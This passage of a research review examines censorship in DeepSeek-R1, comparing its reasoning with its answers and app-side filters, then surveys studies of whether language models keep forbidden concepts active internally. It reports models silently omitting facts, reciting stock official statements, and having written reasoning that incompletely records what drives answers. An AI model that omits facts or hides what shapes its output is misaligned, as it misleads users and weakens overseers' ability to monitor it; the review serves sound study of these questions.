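The last two columns count topics. Qiu and colleagues conclude that R1 suppresses references to transparency, accountability and civic mobilisation, and sometimes amplifies state propaganda language. They note that "innovation", "enhance" and "face" are among the 500 most common words in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. That is weak evidence of propaganda, since "face" would probably be common in any newspaper.

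The method itself could also explain many of the missing words. The words that most often appeared only in V3's answers included "comment", "dimension", "objective", "core", "suggestion" and "improve". V3's prompt was a page of someone's reasoning, and a natural reply would be to review it, perhaps by calling it objective and suggesting improvements. Running the same word comparison on the 20 neutral topics would test this, but Qiu and colleagues don't report doing so. They also don't adjust the counts for length. If V3's answers were longer, R1 would use most words less often, though this wouldn't explain the words R1 used more.

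V3 is also an imperfect standard because it avoids some of the same subjects. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors and found that V3 censored about 13% of them. In those cases, comparing R1's answer with V3's could miss what R1 left out. This may explain why the two models' answers on historical topics were highly similar even though R1 censored about a quarter of those topics.

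The similarity scores raise another problem. They weight each word by how many documents contain it, using the formula

$$\text{IDF}(t) = \log\frac{N}{1+n_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is how many contain the word $t$. With only two documents, a word that appears in one of them gets a weight of log(2/2), which is zero. The score would then ignore exactly the words that one answer omits. Words in both answers would get a negative weight, although Qiu and colleagues say that all the values are non-negative. They probably used a different version of the formula, but readers can't tell which.

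### Text that the app removes

News outlets have widely reported cases in which the model writes sensitive material and the app then deletes it. BGR's *Here's Another Reason Not To Use DeepSeek AI* describes the model's reasoning and answer for one question about free speech in China. In its reasoning, the model planned to "present facts objectively" and perhaps to compare China with the West. It followed this plan in its answer, describing a government that puts state authority above individual rights and writing that "in China, the primary threat is the state itself which actively suppresses dissent". The text then stopped mid-sentence. Fortune (2025) reported a similar deletion after a question about Tiananmen Square, and DW reported one after a question about Taiwan.

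Network traffic suggests that a separate filter does this, although BGR describes it as the AI stopping itself. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 sensitive questions to DeepSeek and four other Chinese chat services in March 2025. They asked each question five times in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and decrypted what the servers sent to the browser. When DeepSeek blocked an answer partway through, the server ended the stream with a content-filter code instead of the usual stop code. These interrupted answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the browser had often received almost the whole answer before the screen showed an error.

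DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, and about 62% of its blocks came during the answer. One question it blocked this way was "Who is the leader of China?", which prompts an answer containing Xi Jinping's name. Blocks during the answer varied between runs. Across the five services, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once in 349 cases, but did so all five times in only 29. This variation is expected when a filter checks sampled text, because only some samples contain the objectionable words. These tests used V3 with web search switched on, so the rates may not apply to R1.

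Qiu and colleagues measured R1's output through the API rather than the app, so in most of their cases the trained model itself may have left the content out. But the "Content Exists Risk" errors show that the API had a filter too, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek hasn't said whether anything intervenes between the reasoning and the answer. Since R1's weights are public, researchers could repeat the audit on their own machines and rule out a company filter.

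### When there is no reasoning to compare

Naseh and colleagues report that R1 avoids Chinese political subjects even when people run it themselves, so some of the avoidance must be in the weights. In their data, R1 skipped its reasoning altogether, answering 97.3% of the 10,030 prompts with a stock statement favourable to China and refusing the other 2.7%. They had selected those prompts because R1 censored them, but they also wrote 2,880 new questions across 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored its answer to every question in 66 of those categories.

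Qiu and colleagues found on-topic reasoning for all but 12 of their topics, while Naseh and colleagues found more censorship. The high rates that Naseh and colleagues found came from R1 itself. The smaller models they tested, which were trained on R1's outputs, censored at most 0.3% of the prompts, so those models can't explain the difference, although Qiu and colleagues suggest they do. The wording of the prompts may matter, since a request to comment on a social issue is less pointed than many direct questions, but neither group tested this.

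R1 can give a stock official statement without any reasoning, so its written reasoning is an incomplete record of what drives its answers. The learned tendency that produces these statements may also make R1 leave things out of its answer when it does reason, even if the reasoning contains no decision to omit them.

### Would neutral topics show the same gap?

Answers on any subject often leave out some of the preceding reasoning because they condense it. None of the 20 neutral topics scored zero, but 20 topics are too few to establish much. If neutral topics scored zero as often as the sensitive ones, a sample of 20 would still contain no zeros about 9% of the time.

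The full range of scores is better evidence. Answers on neutral topics kept more of the topic words, with p-values of 0.001 for events and 0.029 for themes. But the neutral topics weren't about China, so the difference could come from how R1 discusses China generally. The 37 Chinese topics on technology, science, the environment and rural life are a useful check on this, and none of them scored zero either. If they scored zero at the overall rate, this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the two groups were chosen after the results were known.

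Pan and Xu used a better control, comparing the full set of 145 questions with 30 less sensitive ones that were also about Chinese politics. With refusals excluded, Chinese models still gave shorter answers than foreign models on the full set, but their answers to the less sensitive questions were of similar length. Chinese models therefore seem to shorten their answers specifically on sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu didn't compare answers with reasoning, so their result can't show that the missing material had been in the model's context.

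Training data may explain some of the official tone. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese, the language of the R1 audit. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) argue that a model trained on censored text may be less likely to express prohibited views. Training data explains the differences between R1 and V3 less well, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model.

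### Hard and soft censorship in other models

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship, in which a model refuses or a service returns an error, from soft censorship, in which an answer leaves out important elements. Either can be unintentional under these definitions. The study covers 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures, written by 14 models in the six official languages of the United Nations.

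About 3.3% of the responses were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, and DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini also refused often when its default safety filters were on, especially when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

To measure soft censorship, Noels and colleagues checked whether each model's description of a person credited or accused them on points such as human rights or war crimes. They counted an omission when a model's answer lacked a point that at least 80% of the models made. By this measure, GPT-4o left out at least one widely reported crime for 9% of the 310 relevant figures from one group of developed countries. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had higher omission rates than most. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss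 Chinese figures but often omitted points about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look open.

Noels and colleagues didn't adjust these omission rates for answer length, a weakness the DeepSeek audit shares, and the three models with high rates also wrote shorter answers. The standard for what an answer should include came mostly from Western models, which could make other models seem to omit more. For accusations of crimes, only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures had any point on which enough models agreed, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

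### Later models

DeepSeek's next version of R1, released in May 2025, relied less on subtle omission. China Media Project (2025) examined results for 50 sensitive questions from SpeechMap, a project that tests which subjects models will discuss. In Chinese, V3 had answered 52% of the questions completely and the original R1 30%, but the new version answered only one (2%). Most of its other replies were evasive, and many recited government positions. Such stock statements may still be a form of information management, but they are much easier to recognise than missing facts. The new version remained relatively open in English.

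Audits from 2026 separate refusals from slanted answers more carefully. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) scores refusal and state-aligned framing separately, and counts an apology followed by a real answer as an answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a language model to label answers as truthful, deceptive or refusals, which would exclude written refusals from a count like the 72. But that model isn't given the reasoning, so its labels can't show whether a fact omitted from the answer had appeared in the reasoning. No one appears to have repeated the comparison of reasoning and answers on a 2026 DeepSeek model, with neutral Chinese topics as a control and several answers sampled from the same reasoning.

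## What happens to a concept a model is told not to mention

DeepSeek-R1's answers seem to leave out some of what its reasoning contains. An ordinary prompt can create a similar situation, because an instruction to avoid a subject usually has to name it. Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1987, when Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear.

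### The white bear experiment

In the first experiment in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987), 34 students sat alone for five minutes at a time and said whatever came to mind. Half first tried not to think of a white bear, then tried to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in reverse order. All the students rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind, and the researchers counted the rings and the spoken mentions.

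Students who were trying to avoid the bear still reported it about 6.8 times in five minutes. In the second period, when they were free to think about it, they reported it about 22 times, compared with about 16 for students who began by thinking about it freely. Psychologists call this a rebound. A second experiment found a larger rebound, with 34 reports against 15. When students had a single distraction to turn to during suppression, a red Volkswagen, they later reported the bear 21 times instead of 34.

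Wegner and colleagues suggested that people looking for something to think about other than a white bear try the light switch, the room and the experimenter in turn. Each becomes loosely associated with the bear and later reminds them of it. People who use a single distraction form fewer of these associations. Wegner and colleagues doubted that Freud's concept of repression could explain the result, because psychoanalysts usually apply it to threatening thoughts and the thought of a white bear isn't threatening.

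*Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) later proposed two mental processes. An operating process searches for thoughts that fit the intended state of mind, while a monitoring process searches for thoughts that don't, to check whether the operating process is needed. Watching for thoughts of the bear therefore keeps them active. According to *When the Antidote is the Poison*, the operating process needs more mental capacity, so under stress or distraction the monitoring process can have the stronger effect.

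In people, there is better evidence for a rebound after suppression than for an effect during it. According to *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020), earlier meta-analyses consistently found the rebound but mostly failed to find an effect during suppression. One of those analyses, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound.

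The experiments on language models below all keep the instruction in force, so they test for the effect that is mostly absent in people. To test for a rebound, researchers could withdraw the instruction later in a conversation and count how often the model then mentions the bear. They would need to compare that count with one from a conversation that named the bear without forbidding the model to mention it.

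### Looking for the concept in hidden states

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested 17 categories of concept, including white bears, knives and passwords. They wrote 136 prompts on related subjects, each in five versions, and ran them mostly on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | What follows "Describe an arctic environment" |
|---|---|
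| Absent | Nothing |
| Direct mention | A request to include a white bear |
| Direct suppression | An instruction not to mention a white bear |
| Indirect suppression | An instruction not to mention or allude to a large white mammal of the Arctic |
| Unrelated suppression | An instruction not to mention flowers |

They then looked for the concept with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

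$$f(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −2, the total would be 0.5 and the score 0.62. Training sets the weights so that sentences about white bears score high and similar sentences without them, such as one about an unnamed Arctic predator, score low.

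The probes worked fairly well. Their average AUC was 0.86 when applied to the state at the last token, meaning a random sentence with the concept outscored a random one without it 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

At layer 3, the average score was 0.389 when the prompt left the concept out and 0.667 when it forbade the concept. The difference was largest in the first few layers and shrank in deeper ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the instruction briefly makes the concept more accessible, and that later layers reduce this effect as the model moves towards an answer that complies.

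However, prompts that asked for the concept scored only 0.366 at the same layer, slightly less than prompts that never mentioned it, so the score is a poor measure of how active the concept is. Word order may explain the pattern better. The paper's example of direct suppression ends with "white bear", while its example of direct mention ends with "in the description". In an early layer, the state at the last token probably depends most on the nearest words.

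The effect was larger and lasted through nearly all layers when the researchers used mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all tokens. At layer 1, the score rose from 0.160 to 0.792. But this average includes the states for the words "white bear", and prompts that asked for the bear scored 0.761. A probe that only detected the name would give similar results.

### Does the indirect description solve this?

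The probes detected the concept even in the indirect version, which never names it. With mean pooling, the average score across Llama's layers was 0.14 for absent prompts, 0.55 for indirect suppression and 0.77 for direct mention. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B scores followed the same order. The probes therefore do more than recognise a particular word, and the near misses in their training make this result more convincing.

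The experiment doesn't show that the prohibition keeps the concept active, because it has no version that gives the description without the prohibition. The description, a large white mammal of the Arctic, practically defines a polar bear, so a network that understands it should represent a polar bear whether the words before it are "do not mention" or "please include". If the description also scored 0.55 without the prohibition, the prohibition would have added nothing.

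Ramnauth and Scassellati did not find the full white bear effect, in which telling a model not to mention a concept would make the concept easier to detect than asking for it does. Direct mention scored highest, except in a few early layers and individual parts of the network. They say that their evidence is correlational and does not show what the representations do during generation.

Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, the concept's words received less attention when the model was told not to mention the concept than when it was asked to. Attention is the step in which a network, while processing one token, draws on information from others. It has many parallel heads, and each divides a total weight of one among the tokens. The average share given to the concept's words was about 1.2% under a request and 1.0% under a prohibition.

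A minority of heads did the opposite, and in one the share was 6.8 percentage points higher under suppression. That head also gave the concept's words more weight than when the prompt forbade something unrelated. This second comparison rests on only seven pairs of prompts, presumably because a prompt about avoiding flowers rarely contains words for a white bear. Averaged over all heads, the seven pairs showed no clear difference.

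### Do the answers drift towards the forbidden concept?

The researchers also measured how similar in meaning each of the model's answers was to the concept.

| Version | Answers that name the concept | Average similarity | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Direct mention | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Direct suppression | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| Indirect suppression | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
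| Unrelated suppression | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

On matched prompts, answers were closer to the concept by 0.012 when models were told not to mention it than when the prompt left it out. The difference is statistically reliable, but it is only a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. For example, Ramnauth and Scassellati report that models told not to mention self-harm often turned to crisis management and safety planning. That would count as management, but a sensible answer to the prompt may have included those topics anyway.

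Telling the model to avoid an unrelated concept is the more useful comparison, and the result seems to contradict the claim. Answers were closer to white bears when the model was told to avoid flowers than when it was told to avoid white bears. On matched prompts the difference was 0.0115, about as large as the effect the paper emphasises. So being told to avoid something may have had a general effect on the answers, and forbidding white bears may also have pushed them away from white bears.

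Even this comparison is unreliable, because the paper's analyses of suppression exclude answers that named the concept. The direct suppression group has 33 fewer answers than the other groups, and the indirect suppression group has 28 fewer. If those answers are missing because they named the concept, the true rates of naming it are about 8% and 7%, not zero, and the instruction did little to keep the word out.

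The exclusion also removes the answers likely to be most similar to the concept, but only from some groups. If answers naming the concept had an average similarity of 0.5, removing them would lower the average for unrelated suppression to about 0.271, below the 0.284 for direct suppression, and the finding would reverse. Excluding these answers from every group would show whether the finding holds.

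### A decodable concept can be an unlikely word

A probe and the output layer can read different parts of the same hidden state. Suppose the final state has two numbers. The first is high when the text relates to bears, and the second is the score of the word "bear". If they are 4 and −5, a probe that reads the first gives a 98% probability that the text relates to bears, while the word "bear", competing with one other word that scores 0, has a probability of 0.7%.

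The word's probability therefore has to be measured separately. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using 2,500 questions that call for a one-word answer. Rana asked each question with and without an instruction not to use the expected word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. With the instruction, Rana sampled 16 answers per question at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

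The published averages imply that the forbidden word had a probability of about 49% without the instruction and appeared in about 23% of samples with it. The instruction worked much better for words the model was unlikely to choose anyway. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of samples when its original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

The instruction backfired on about one question in six, raising the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the greedy answer broke the instruction and 13% of the cases where it obeyed. Some of these rises may be tiny. The clearest cases were 62 questions where the word had been unlikely but the greedy answer used it, which made up 6% of the questions where the word had been unlikely. The average rise in these cases was 41 percentage points. Rana attributes these rises to the instruction naming the word, but the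 experiment did not test a version that named the word without forbidding it.

Rana also converted the hidden states of earlier layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. For questions where the word had been very likely but the greedy answer avoided it, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 of 28 and then fell to an average of 22%. So a concept can be prominent shortly before the output and still lose most of its probability at the end. The results come from one model and one author, who found errors in the paper's first version and reran every experiment.

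The party game Taboo gives a more natural test, since players must describe a word without using any of the related words listed on a card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 Italian cards. Gemma-3-4B gave a valid description for 34.0% of the cards when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words and 91.2% when it did, so listing the words made them much rarer in its descriptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it reasoned first and 72.2% when it didn't.

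Candussio and colleagues also pushed Gemma's hidden states away from patterns linked to the forbidden words, without naming the words in the prompt. This produced valid descriptions for only 55.7% of the cards. The pattern that best identifies a word inside a model may have a limited effect on whether the model writes it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, but their measure can't support it. They report that nine open models became more likely to output a word after an instruction not to mention it. They followed the instruction with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and used the word's probability after the longest distractions as the baseline. A word that becomes less likely as more text follows its last mention will show a "rebound" on this measure, whether or not the prompt forbade it. Some of the nine models, such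 as GPT-2 Small, had not been trained to follow instructions, and gpt-oss-20b showed little or no rebound.

### Telling a model not to think about aquariums

Lindsey, who made a Claude model accept an inserted word by planting a concept in its activations, also tested whether instructions could change those activations. He asked Claude models to copy out a sentence and, while doing so, either to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" or not to think about it. On each token of the copied sentence, he compared the activations $a$ with the pattern $v$ for that word, using cosine similarity:

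$$\cos(a,v) = \frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity to the patterns for other words served as a baseline.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, the opposite of an ironic effect. Most models still represented the word above baseline when told not to think about it. In 16 randomly chosen examples with Claude Opus 4.1, this happened often but not always, and the strength of the representation varied from token to token with no obvious pattern.

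This is better evidence of persistence than an average over the whole prompt, because the copied sentence had nothing to do with aquariums. But the baseline words never appeared in the prompt, so mentioning aquariums at all could explain the difference. Lindsey also tested sentences that only mention the word, such as a remark that the user does or doesn't often think about it. The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent, so the models were responding to the instruction to think. The test doesn't show whether "don't think about aquariums" leaves a stronger trace than a neutral remark about aquariums.

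The trace faded to the baseline by the final layer in Opus 4.1 but remained in the older Claude 3 models. Lindsey concludes that Opus 4.1 can represent the word with effectively no influence on its output. Recording the probability of "aquarium" at each token would test that conclusion directly.

### When training does the suppressing

All of these experiments suppress a concept with an instruction in the prompt. The instruction doesn't change the weights, so it can't have removed any information about bears from the network, and deleting the instruction restores the original probabilities. Training does change the weights, so it could remove the concept.

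*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on American party politics, where the suppressed behaviour is taking a side. Given a sentence about Medicare for All to complete, the base model generated text calling the policy a disaster, while the tuned model generated a neutral description.

Tam trained a linear probe on the tuned model's hidden states at layer 18, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.935. Its weights define a direction, and Tam measured how far along it each model's hidden states lay for 84 prompts. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), and the tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07).

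A sparse autoencoder gave more detail. This second network rewrites a hidden state as a combination of 64 patterns, or features, from a learned set of 32,768. Tam identified five features linked to partisan content, such as attacks on President Biden. They were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model, but all five were at zero on every prompt in the tuned model.

Tam then added individual features to the hidden states while the models generated text. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that preference training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output.

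Tam cautions that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan, since the probe learned its direction from the tuned model alone. Finding out whether the partisan structure existed before tuning would take a separate probe trained on the base model. The paper also points out that steering moved the partisan score equally in both models, but this follows from arithmetic, because adding the same pattern to any hidden state shifts the score by the same amount, whatever the network contains.

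The prompt format could also explain some of the narrowing. If the tuned model received its prompts in chat format and Tam read the state at the end, every prompt would have ended with the same marker, which would make the scores more alike. The paper doesn't specify the format or where Tam read the state.

A score along this direction does not always reflect politics, either. The tuned model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Tam traced 68% of that figure to a constant inherited from the tweets. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to formal, numbered text, a style that Republicans happened to use more in this collection.

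The probe's success on the tweets and earlier work that Tam cites are the best evidence that partisan structure survives in the tuned model. In that earlier work, pushing the tuned model's hidden states along the full partisan direction changed its answers and sometimes reversed their stance, so training did not fully disconnect this structure from the model's output. In the examples Tam published, however, changing individual features no longer changed the text.
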